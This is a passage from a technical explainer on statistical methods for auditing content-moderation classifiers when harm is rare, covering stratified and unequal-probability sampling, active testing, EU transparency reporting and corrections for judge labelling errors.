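The standard error is √38,900, or about 197 messages. With 10,000 messages drawn at random from the whole stream, it would be 316.

Harmful messages with low scores cause 85% of the remaining variance, so reading more high-scoring messages hardly helps. If reviewers read 9,000 more high-scoring messages, covering all 10,000, and still read 9,000 low-scoring ones, the standard error would fall only to 182. If they read 9,000 more low-scoring messages instead, it would fall to about 150.

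Much of the gain also comes just from reviewing the 800 flagged messages separately. This fixes the number caught at 600, so the auditor has to estimate only the 400 missed. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would give that estimate a standard error of 200. Dividing the unflagged messages by score as well, with 1,000 labels for the 9,200 closest to the threshold and 9,000 for the rest, lowers the standard error to 184. The scores add little here because three-quarters of the missed harmful messages have low scores.

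The low-scoring sample should contain only about three harmful messages, each of which represents 110 in the estimate. If it contains none, which has a 7% chance of happening, the auditor would estimate a total of about 700 harmful messages, and the standard error of 77 would not reflect the 300 missed. The rule of three is safer because it shows that finding no harmful messages in a sample of 9,000 is compatible with up to 330 in the low-scoring group.

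### How to allocate the labels

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when the number reviewed in each group is proportional to

N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h))

A group should get more labels if it is large or if its messages are a mixture of harmful and harmless. A group where almost everything is harmless needs few labels, unless it is enormous. In the example, the rule assigns 1,290 labels to the high-scoring group, which lowers the standard error by only about one message compared with assigning 1,000. But a poor allocation can lose most of the benefit of grouping. If reviewers read 1% of each group, they read only 100 high-scoring messages, and the standard error is 307, almost as high as without groups.

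The auditor doesn't know p_h in advance. Wei, Zufall and Jia solve this with a pilot in which reviewers label a fixed number of messages from each group. The auditor then uses the results to divide the remaining labels among the groups. The auditor adds one imaginary harmful message and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot sample, so that a group with no harmful messages in its pilot sample still gets some of the remaining labels.

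A bad classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. The classifier only affects which messages reviewers sample most often. People still decide whether each sampled message is harmful, and the estimate weights each group by its size.

### A simulation with news comments

Wei, Zufall and Jia tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites, each rated for toxicity by at least ten people. Because every comment was already labelled, they could hide the labels, reveal only those that an auditor would pay for, and compare the result with the truth. They used about 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic.

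The audited filter removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It had a precision of 58% and a recall of 33%, but its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, was nearly 95%. A filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of 94%.

Among the comments that the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic. The table shows how many labels the researchers needed to estimate that share to within 20% of its true value. With that margin of error, estimated recall falls between 28.9% and 37.9%. The practical methods sorted the comments by a model's toxicity score, split them into eight groups of equal size, and used 50 pilot labels in each group.

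| Sampling method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random | 2,247 |
| Groups from a simple word-based model | 1,242 |
| Groups from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model | 940 |
| Best possible groups and allocation with RoBERTa | 353 |

RoBERTa saved 58% of the labels, although the last row can't be achieved in practice because it requires the labels in advance. Poor choices of groups and allocation did no better than random sampling. Adding more groups didn't always help, because each group needs its own pilot and some of those labels are wasted.

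The saving of 1,300 labels doesn't count the roughly 11,000 labelled comments, selected from 100,000, that the researchers used to train RoBERTa. A moderation service usually has a suitable classifier already, so it could ignore these training labels. But its saving would probably differ, because toxicity is about 100 times as common among this dataset's unfiltered comments as missed harm is in the running example. When Wei, Zufall and Jia made toxicity rarer by requiring a larger share of annotators to agree, the method still needed fewer labels than random sampling, but it needed larger pilots, and adding groups no longer helped.

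### A test on Reddit

The same researchers then estimated the share of personal attacks that six Reddit communities removed in December 2022. They trained RoBERTa on attacks in a seventh community, sorted the visible comments in each of the six into eight groups by the model's score, and had 50 comments from each group labelled, or 400 per community. They had no text for most removed comments, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed attack, which makes the estimated recall an upper bound. The estimate covers removals by people as well as by software.

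| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Highest possible recall | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% | 7–14% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% | 9–19% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% | 10–22% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% | 12–26% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% | 28–54% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% | 70–92% |

The ranges in the last column are recalculated from the number of attacks found, treating the 400 labels as a simple random sample. The paper's printed ranges, such as 9.2% to 10.7% for r/politics, are much narrower and can't be right. The paper calculates that estimating the share of attacks in r/politics to within 20% of its value takes 1,033 labels, so 400 labels can't give the 8% precision that the printed range implies. Stratification would narrow the recalculated ranges a little. The recalculated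 ranges still support the contrast between r/politics and r/legaladvice, but not the order of the four communities with the lowest recall.

The figure for r/legaladvice is also the most likely to be far too high, because moderators there remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removed comments were personal attacks, recall would be 34% instead of 84%. A small sample of removed comments would have settled this, but the researchers couldn't draw one.

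### What EU law requires platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires reports on automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools (Article 15(1)(e)). Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official EU language (Article 42(2)(c)). In response, Wei, Zufall and Jia argue that accuracy should mean precision and recall, since a filter that misses two-thirds of toxic comments can still make 95% of its decisions correctly.

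Under the reporting templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which have applied to data since July 2025, platforms are to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system and describe the method. The templates specify these figures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes recall impossible to calculate, because the violations a system misses are in the content it did not remove. The instructions do not require a sample of that content, but they do include a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. A platform that estimates this exposure from random views already has much of the data it needs for recall.

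*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that, before the templates, many platforms gave no clear method for the statistics in their reports. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first reports that follow the templates, covering July to December 2025. All eight platforms they studied gave overall figures. Facebook and Instagram also reported on all 24 official languages, and X on seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

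The three overall figures reveal something about how the platforms tested their systems. If all three come from the same set of items, then

share of violating items = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall · (1/precision − 1)]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
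| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

For user posts, the platforms with recall above 90% seem to have used test sets in which most items broke the rules. Most posts in a random sample would not break the rules, so these platforms probably didn't choose the items at random. Measured recall would be too high if the violating items came from content that classifiers or users had already flagged, but not if they were representative of all violations on the platform. Facebook's figures are compatible with a sample of ordinary content, and its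 recall is only 52%, even though its accuracy rounds to 100%.

Snapchat's figures can't all come from a single set of items, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. The company may have averaged results from several systems or countries, and other platforms may have done the same. If so, the shares implied by their figures are unreliable. YouTube's recall is 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for ads, and the first figure is so low that it may measure something different. Trujillo and colleagues also question whether the two are comparable.

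Even when the rules name precision and recall, platforms can choose what data to calculate accuracy from. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, identifies three options the rules permit: the outcomes of user complaints, a new review of sampled decisions, or a verbal description with no measurement. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of decisions that complaints did not overturn, it can improve its score by granting fewer complaints. Complaints about removals also contain no information about harmful posts that stayed up.

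User reports can provide an upper bound on a platform's recall. Suppose a platform correctly removed T items and later confirmed, after user reports, that it had missed C others. Then recall is at most T/(T + C). This holds even if users report few violations, because unreported misses can only lower recall. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, for which recall is at most 88%. T must include violations removed by every route, or the bound will be too low.

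In the running example, the classifier caught 600 harmful messages and another 40 are confirmed misses, so its recall is at most 94%. That rules out a claim of 99%, but the true recall is 60%, and estimating it requires sampling the unflagged messages that nobody reported.

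## Sampling with unequal but known probabilities

In a stratified audit, every message in a group has the same chance of review. An auditor can instead give each message its own inclusion probability, based on its classifier score, its number of views or anything else known before the review. The probabilities can differ widely, as long as none is zero and the auditor records them.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimate

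Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to estimate a total from such a sample. Each harmful message that reviewers find counts as 1 divided by its inclusion probability, π:

estimated number of harmful messages = sum of 1/π over the harmful messages found

If reviewers find three harmful messages whose probabilities of being sampled were 0.5, 0.02 and 0.005, the messages count as 2, 50 and 200, giving an estimate of 252 harmful messages in total. To estimate recall, the auditor divides the total weight of the harmful messages that the classifier flagged by the total weight of all the harmful messages found.

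Inverse-propensity weighting uses the same formula with the labelling propensity in place of π. The labelling propensity has to be guessed, but the auditor chooses π and can make it positive for every message, including those with a harm that nobody has labelled before. The audit also records which messages reviewers found harmless, so these can be told apart from unlabelled messages.

If the auditor decides independently whether to label each message, with probability π, the variance of the estimate is the sum of 1/π − 1 over all harmful messages in the stream. For a fixed number of labels, the expected variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the chance that the message is harmful. A message with a 4% chance of being harmful should therefore be ten times as likely to be labelled as one with a 0.04% chance. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) finds that deciding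 on each item independently also gives better estimates of F1 than importance sampling, the more common method, which draws items one after another with unequal probabilities.

### When the scores are misleading

The auditor doesn't know each message's chance of being harmful and usually has to rely on a classifier's score. A wrong score doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate too variable to be useful. In the running example, 300 of the 1,000 harmful messages have low scores. Suppose the auditor samples each of these with probability π = 1 in 100,000 and counts the other 700 almost perfectly. In 99.7% of audits, reviewers would find none of the 300, and the estimate would be about 700. In nearly all the rest, they would find one, and the estimate would be about 100,700. The estimates would average 1,000, the true count, but no single audit would come close to it.

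Reserving some of the labels for random sampling prevents this. Liskowski and Schmaus (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, do so in a database system where a low-compute model filters records and a higher-compute model checks some of its decisions. The chance of drawing a record is a mixture of a part proportional to the square root of the first model's score and a part equal for all records. They warn that without the equal part, the system could miss a whole group of positives that the first model scores too low, which would bias its recall estimates.

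If the auditor in the running example spreads 5,000 of the 10,000 labels evenly over the stream, every message has a π of at least 0.5%, so each labelled message counts as at most 200 messages. The 300 harmful messages with low scores then add at most 244 to the standard error. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have a standard error of 316, so the scores still help even though they are wrong for 30% of the harm.

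Another safeguard is to combine unequal probabilities with stratified sampling. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the items into groups, allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size, and gives suspicious items within each group a higher chance of being sampled. One of its datasets has 342,035 items, of which the classifier gets 0.44% wrong. With 500 labels, the mean squared error of the estimated error rate was 2.6 times smaller than with random sampling when using groups alone, 4.2 times smaller with unequal probabilities alone, and 6.3 times smaller with both. On a small breast-cancer dataset, unequal probabilities alone did no better than random sampling (a factor of 0.92, with a standard error of 0.07), while using both made the mean squared error 1.65 times smaller.

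These figures come from a selection of the settings the researchers tried, so an auditor who must choose the groups and probabilities in advance may gain less. The experiments also measure the overall error rate, which is a poor guide to recall when harm is rare.

### The best sample for estimating F1

F1 is a ratio, so the best sample for estimating it differs from the best sample for counting harm. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the sampling distribution with the lowest variance. Let c be the chance that a message is harmful and G the classifier's true F1. The chance of drawing a message should be proportional to

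√(c·(1 − G)² + (1 − c)·G²/4) if the classifier flagged it

(G/2)·√c if it did not

Harmless messages that the classifier didn't flag don't affect F1. An unflagged message is therefore worth reading only because it might be harmful, and its chance of selection approaches zero as c approaches zero.

In the running example, G is 2/3. A typical flagged message has c = 0.75, which gives 0.333, and a typical unflagged one has c = 0.0004, which gives 0.0067. The auditor should therefore be 50 times as likely to draw a given flagged message as a given unflagged one. But there are so many unflagged messages that they still receive 96% of the labels.

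The formula can't be applied directly because it contains G, which the auditor wants to estimate, and c, which is unknown before the review. Sawade and colleagues replaced c with the classifier's score, which works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the messages with a score of 0.3 are harmful. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017), a paper on finding duplicate records in databases, instead updates its estimates of G and c as labels come in. Using earlier results to decide which test items to label next is called active testing.

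### Alternating between calibration and sampling

Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, developed an active testing method for image categories that make up 0.1% of a dataset or less. It works as follows:

1. Start with a guess that F1 is 0.5 and a rough calibration curve based on the classifier's own decisions.
2. Calculate the sampling distribution from Sawade's formula, draw ten images and label them.
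3. Use the labels to fit a new calibration curve, which converts each score into a probability and can only rise as the score rises.
4. Estimate F1 from the weighted labels, then repeat from step 2 with twice as many new labels.

The final estimate is a weighted average over the last few rounds. The method also estimates the variance of this average, so the auditor can stop when the result is precise enough.

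The researchers tested it on image classifiers trained with few labels, treating each category as a separate yes-or-no task. They compared it with several other methods, including Sawade's, and measured the error against F1 on the fully labelled dataset.

| Dataset | Images | Typical positives per category | Where the method had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, training images | Over 1 million | About 1,200 | Below 600 labels |
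| ImageNet, validation images | 50,000 | 50 | Below 300 labels |
| iNaturalist | 95,986 | About 20 | Below 100 labels |

On the largest dataset, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 with fewer than 100 labels, which means a typical error of less than 0.1 in F1. The paper's headline result is a variance of 0.005 with 100 labels, or a 95% interval of about ±0.14. This is precise enough to tell a good classifier from a bad one, but not to choose between F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.70. Labelling 50,000 random images still gave a variance of 0.003, so by that measure 100 selected labels were as useful as roughly 30,000 random ones.

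Sawade's method, which uses the raw scores, had larger errors, so calibration accounts for part of the gain. Labels selected for one classifier could also be used to evaluate the other two, with at most twice the mean squared error. The weights depend only on how the auditor drew the sample, so they are valid for any classifier, which is useful for comparing a current classifier with a possible replacement.

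### Restricting the sample to high scores

To save labels, Poms and colleagues sample only from the 3 · (i + 1) · n highest-scoring items in round i, where n is the number of items the classifier flagged. They acknowledge that this can miss false negatives, but say the reduction in variance "far outweighs the slight bias introduced".

The ImageNet results support this, and the measured errors include any such bias. An image classifier that misses a baby stroller will often still give the image a fairly high stroller score. But a harm classifier can give a very low score to a harmful example, such as a drug offer in new slang.

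In the running example, the classifier flags 800 messages. After five rounds the auditor has 310 labels, and the range has grown to 14,400 messages, or 1.4% of the stream. If the 300 low-scoring harmful messages are spread evenly over the other 990,000, the range contains about 701 of the 1,000 harmful messages. The method would therefore estimate a recall of 86% instead of the true 60%, and an F1 of 0.80 instead of the true 0.67. The squared bias in F1 is about 0.018, more than three times the 0.005 variance the researchers reached with 100 labels.

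Further rounds would not solve the problem. The range grows by only 2,400 messages per round while the number of new labels doubles, so the auditor would run out of messages to label within the range in the twelfth round, when it covers about 3% of the stream. The method's variance estimate would not reveal this problem, because it covers only messages within the range. Liskowski and Schmaus warn of a similar problem with sampling only where a model is uncertain. If the first thresholds are wrong, the sample never includes the records needed to correct them, so Liskowski and Schmaus sample from all remaining records.

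Removing the restriction to high-scoring messages lets the estimate cover all messages but requires many more labels. If the auditor knows only the average chance of harm in each of three groups (the 800 flagged messages, the next 9,200 by score and the remaining 990,000), even the best sampling distribution needs about 10,000 labels for a variance of 0.005. With a few hundred labels, an auditor can estimate F1 among the highest-scoring messages and should report that it applies only to them. If they also read 300 random messages from the rest and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm there is still 1%, or about 9,900 missed messages.

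### Active testing since 2025

Researchers have continued to improve active testing, mostly on tasks other than harm classification. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose which items to label and adds a running estimate of the method's error.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use the predictions of a strong model to lower the variance. Applied to a count of harmful messages, the idea is to start from the number that the strong model predicts and use the audit to estimate its mistakes:

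estimated number = predicted number + sum of (true label − predicted label)/π over the sample

Wrong predictions don't bias this estimate, because the second term corrects them on average. Suppose a strong model reads the 999,200 unflagged messages and marks 500 as harmful, including 300 of the 400 that the classifier missed. If reviewers read all 500 and a random 1% of the rest, the standard error of the number missed is about 100, all of it from the 100 harmful messages that both models missed. Without the strong model, a random sample of 10,000 would give a standard error of 200. In the paper's experiments, on tabular data and images, the method needed substantially fewer labels than existing methods to produce accurate confidence intervals.

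*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closer to AI safety, but it tests the model that produces the text rather than the classifier. It estimates how often a language model answers a given request harmfully by sampling answers from a second model and weighting each by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. The second model can produce harmful answers far more often, so even a small sample contains more of them. A harm classifier labels the answers, so the estimate leaves out any harm it can't recognise.

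A related result on training data suggests that classifier scores are a poor guide to unfamiliar harm. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers from initial labels that left out some targeted groups, with about 1% of the texts positive. Selecting further training examples by the classifier's uncertainty recovered less of the omitted hate speech than selecting at random, and overall metrics such as F1 did not show the difference. In an audit, weighting would correct for such selection on average, but only if the neglected texts had a reasonable chance of being sampled.

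### How Pinterest samples what users see

Pinterest has used unequal probabilities every day for over a year to measure the prevalence of content that violates its policies, as a share of views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Each item viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

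weight = views^ν · (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that keeps every weight above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the sample. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the chance of drawing an item is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. An item with 10,000 views and a score of 0.5 is 250 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.02.

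New items may not have a risk score yet. Pinterest can give them the day's median score, which gives them about the same chance of selection as an ordinary item with the same number of views. If it used zero instead, a new scam could spread for hours with almost no chance of selection.

A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system calculates

prevalence = sum of (views/p) over violating items / sum of (views/p) over all sampled items

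where p is the chance of drawing the item. Since p is nearly proportional to views times risk score, the views cancel, and each item counts as 1 divided by its risk score. An item with a score of 0.02 counts 25 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. The same sample can give separate figures for each country or part of the site, because Pinterest stores where each item's views came from.

Using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. The saving in labels is harder to judge because uneven weights cancel some of the gain. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, the scores raised the share of violating items from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval 46% narrower. Sampling by views alone would need about 3.4 times as many labels to produce an interval that narrow.

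Relying more heavily on the scores eventually makes the estimate worse. Compared with γ = 1, the simulated interval was about 15% narrower with γ = 2 but 2.9 times as wide with γ = 4. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the result. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violating items.

They also made the simulated scores less accurate, to imitate a safety model that has gone out of date. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. This test is weak evidence about confident misses, because the simulation contains very few. Before the scores are made less accurate, only about one violating item in 6,000 has a score below 0.2, and the simulated population has about 1,500 violating items. In the simulation ε is one in a million, too small to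 help much. A violating item with a score of 0.001 would be 1/500 as likely to be sampled as an equally popular item with a score of 0.5, and would count 500 times as much if sampled.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential but reports the smallest week-to-week change it can reliably detect. That change is 6.0% of the prevalence in an area with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% in one with 100,000 and 5.0% in one with 10,000. By the paper's own formula, the daily 95% intervals are about ±6.5% to ±8.5% of the prevalence. An interval of ±6.5% requires roughly 900 violating items. Prevalence in the area with 10,000 daily labels would have to be at least about 0.8% to yield that many, even with the scores raising the rate of violating items in the sample elevenfold. For harm that accounts for one view in a thousand, the same precision would take about 80,000 labels a day.

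### From prevalence to recall

Prevalence measures the harm users saw, but recall also depends on the harm the classifier stopped. Suppose the classifier in the running example removes the 800 flagged messages before anyone sees them, and each remaining message gets ten views. The 400 missed harmful messages account for 0.04% of views. Prevalence would also be about 0.04% if the classifier had caught only 100 harmful messages and missed the same 400, but recall would be 20% instead of 60%.

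To calculate recall, the operator must save the classifier's decision on each item and review a random sample of what it removed. Missed and removed items must also be counted in the same unit, and counting items is simplest because removed items have few or no views. The operator can estimate the number of missed items from the existing sample by counting each violating item as 1 divided by its inclusion probability, without multiplying by views. This estimate will be less precise, because a design that favours popular items finds few of the rarely viewed ones. It also leaves out items that nobody viewed, which cannot enter the sample.

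Recall measured in views would better reflect the harm prevented, but the operator has to predict how many views the removed items would have received. If the classifier only attaches a warning and leaves the item up, no prediction is needed. Recall in views is then the weighted views of violating items with a warning divided by the weighted views of all violating items, and both totals come from the same sample.

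### Asking about a random subset of categories

These designs sample items, but an auditor can also sample categories. With a taxonomy of 200 categories, fully reviewing one message takes 200 questions. Schultheis and colleagues recommend test sets with a controlled bias, like the Yahoo song ratings, where each listener rated 10 random songs out of 1,000. If reviewers check each message against 10 random categories, each category has a known probability of 10/200 = 0.05 of being checked, so each positive answer counts 20 times.

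The table compares this with a full review for a category that applies to 0.5% of messages. It assumes that a reviewer takes ten seconds to read a message and one second per question.

| Design | Messages | Hours of review | Expected positives in the category | Standard error of the estimated 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 categories | 10,000 | 583 | 50 | 0.07 points |
| 10 random categories | 10,000 | 56 | 2.5 | 0.32 points |
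| 10 random categories, same hours as a full review | 105,000 | 583 | 26 | 0.10 points |

For the same number of messages, the subset takes about a tenth of the time, but its variance is 20 times as high. For the same reviewing time, its variance is still almost twice as high, because reviewers using the subset spend half their time reading. If reading took no time, the two designs would be equally precise for a single category.

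The subset design estimates the total number of violations across all categories more precisely than full review if harms tend to occur together. Suppose 0.5% of messages are harmful and each of these belongs to five categories. A full review of 10,000 messages finds about 250 violations, but they come from only about 50 messages. In the same number of hours, the subset design covers 105,000 messages, about 525 of them harmful, and the variance of the estimated total is less than half as large. Short lists may also produce better answers, since few reviewers will think carefully about 200 categories for every message.

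The auditor can vary the probabilities here too. For example, reviewers could always check the five categories that a classifier considers most likely, plus five random ones from the other 195. A positive answer would count once in the first group and 39 times in the second. If the auditor also samples the messages, the two probabilities multiply. If a message has a 1% chance of review and a category has a 5% chance of being checked, reviewers have a 0.05% chance of checking that category for that message, so a positive answer counts 2,000 times.

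If every message had the same chance of review, the factor of 20 cancels when calculating recall in a single category, so recall is the share of the positives found by reviewers that the classifier had flagged. Correcting recall per message also requires the probabilities that labels are missing together, which the auditor knows here. The chance that reviewers consider both of two given categories is (10/200) · (9/199), or about 0.23%, so each message found to belong to both counts as about 442. An auditor who needs to know how often two harms occur together would do better to ask about both on every message.

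## Errors in the audit's own labels

All these sampling designs assume that reviewers label the sampled messages correctly. If a harmless message had a 0.5% chance of entering the sample and a reviewer wrongly marks it as harmful, that mistake adds 200 to the estimated number of harmful messages. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of such mistakes grows with it.

The judge, meaning the person or language model that labels the sample, has its own sensitivity (the share of harmful messages it marks as harmful) and specificity (the share of harmless messages it leaves unmarked).

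### Why rarity magnifies a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels all 1,000,000 messages in the running example. It marks 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones as harmful. That makes 10,890 marked messages, or 1.09% of the stream, and only about 8% of them are harmful.

An auditor who trusted these labels would overestimate prevalence elevenfold. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the auditor would also underestimate recall, at 5% instead of 60%, because the classifier flagged only about 542 of the 10,890 marked messages.

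*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence, shows that at least half of a judge's "harmful" labels can be right only if its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate is at least (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the ratio must be at least 999, but this judge's ratio is 90. With 90% sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 99.91%. The bound also applies to human reviewers. If a reviewer found every harmful message but mislabelled one harmless message in a thousand, about half of the reviewer's "harmful" labels would be wrong at this prevalence.

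### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows both error rates, simple algebra removes their effect. The judge's marks come from harmful messages it recognised and harmless ones it misjudged:

share marked = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (share marked + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

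For the judge above, this is 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is correct.

Correcting a prevalence estimate for labelling errors may make little difference when positives are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automated detector to look for security flaws in add-on "skills" for AI agents and found them in 26.1% of skills. A check of 200 skills put the detector's sensitivity at 82.5% and its specificity at 94.2%, and correcting for these error rates changed the estimate to 26.5%. With the same error rates and a true prevalence of 0.1%, the detector would flag 5.9% of items. Corrections can also be large when prevalence is well above 0.1%. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police logs, a model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered this to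 5.0%.

When harm is rare, the correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. The table shows how the corrected estimate is affected when the auditor assumes 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity but the actual values are slightly different. True prevalence is 0.10% in every row.

| The judge's real error rates | Share marked | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.09% | 0.10% |
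| Specificity 98.9% | 1.19% | 0.21% |
| Specificity 99.1% | 0.99% | −0.01% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 1.08% | 0.09% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of 10 points in sensitivity changes it by about a tenth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for small errors in a judge's assumed rates. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an error in the false-positive rate causes 999 times as much bias as an equal error in sensitivity.

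### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It works like the prediction-powered version of active testing, but in its basic form people label a simple random sample:

estimate = share the judge marks in the stream − average of (judge's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose people label 100,000 random messages and find 100 harmful ones (0.1%), while the judge marks 1,089 as harmful (1.089%). The judge's average error is 0.989 percentage points, and subtracting that from 1.089% gives the 0.1% that people found.

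A refined version called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average in the stream − judge's average in the sample)

With λ = 1 and a large stream, this is essentially the first formula. The best λ is close to the share of marked messages that are harmful minus the share of unmarked messages that are harmful, which is about 0.08 for this judge. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

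Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on simulated sets of 2,000 items, with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. The judge's raw average was often far off, and its 90% confidence intervals missed the true value much too often. All the corrected methods had roughly the right coverage. Rogan-Gladen had the largest remaining bias, especially with 20 labels, and its intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those of PPI++. With 20 labels and a prevalence of 10%, about one sample in eight contains no positives, so the auditor can't calculate sensitivity from it.

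They then tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Every comparison had a human label, but they used only a tenth of the labels for correction. For some pairs of chatbots, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but were 76 to 96 points wide out of a possible 100.

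The lowest prevalence in the simulations was 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% in the running example. Newer work has the same limitation. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, 55% of which are misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. An interval that wide would be useless for estimating a harm rate of 0.1%.

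The table uses Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to show how many random human labels each method needs to estimate prevalence to within 20% of its true value. It assumes a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a very large stream that the judge labels in full. Without a judge, the estimate would need 96,000 human labels.

| Judge's specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
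|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,210,000 | 960,000 | 89,000 |
| 99.9% | 129,000 | 105,000 | 55,000 |
| 99.99% | 23,000 | 19,000 | 18,000 |

When the judge's specificity is 99%, the first two methods need at least ten times as many human labels as using no judge, while PPI++ needs only 7% fewer. The judge is very useful only when its false-positive rate is well below the prevalence.

Shen and colleagues make somewhat better use of a small human-labelled sample by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful but small compared with a tenfold shortfall.

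In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a given limit, using a judge whose error rates are estimated from a small human-labelled set. The test beat human labels alone when the judge was good, although prediction-powered methods usually did better still. When failures are rare, the judge needs very high specificity. For certifying that a true failure rate of 0.1% is below 0.2%, their formula implies that a judge with 90% sensitivity improves on human labels only if its specificity is above about 99.96%. They also warn that the normal approximations behind the test may fail when failures are rare.

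### Sending only the judge's positives to people

A common shortcut is to have people check only the messages that the judge marked. In the example, they would read 10,890 messages, keep 900 and discard the 9,990 false alarms, which were the larger problem.

But nobody reads the 100 harmful messages that the judge missed, so the audit counts them as harmless. The missing-label problem therefore recurs in the audit, with the judge's sensitivity as the labelling propensity. The reviewed positives can't be used to estimate that sensitivity, because people would confirm the same 900 messages whether the judge had missed 100 others or 10,000.

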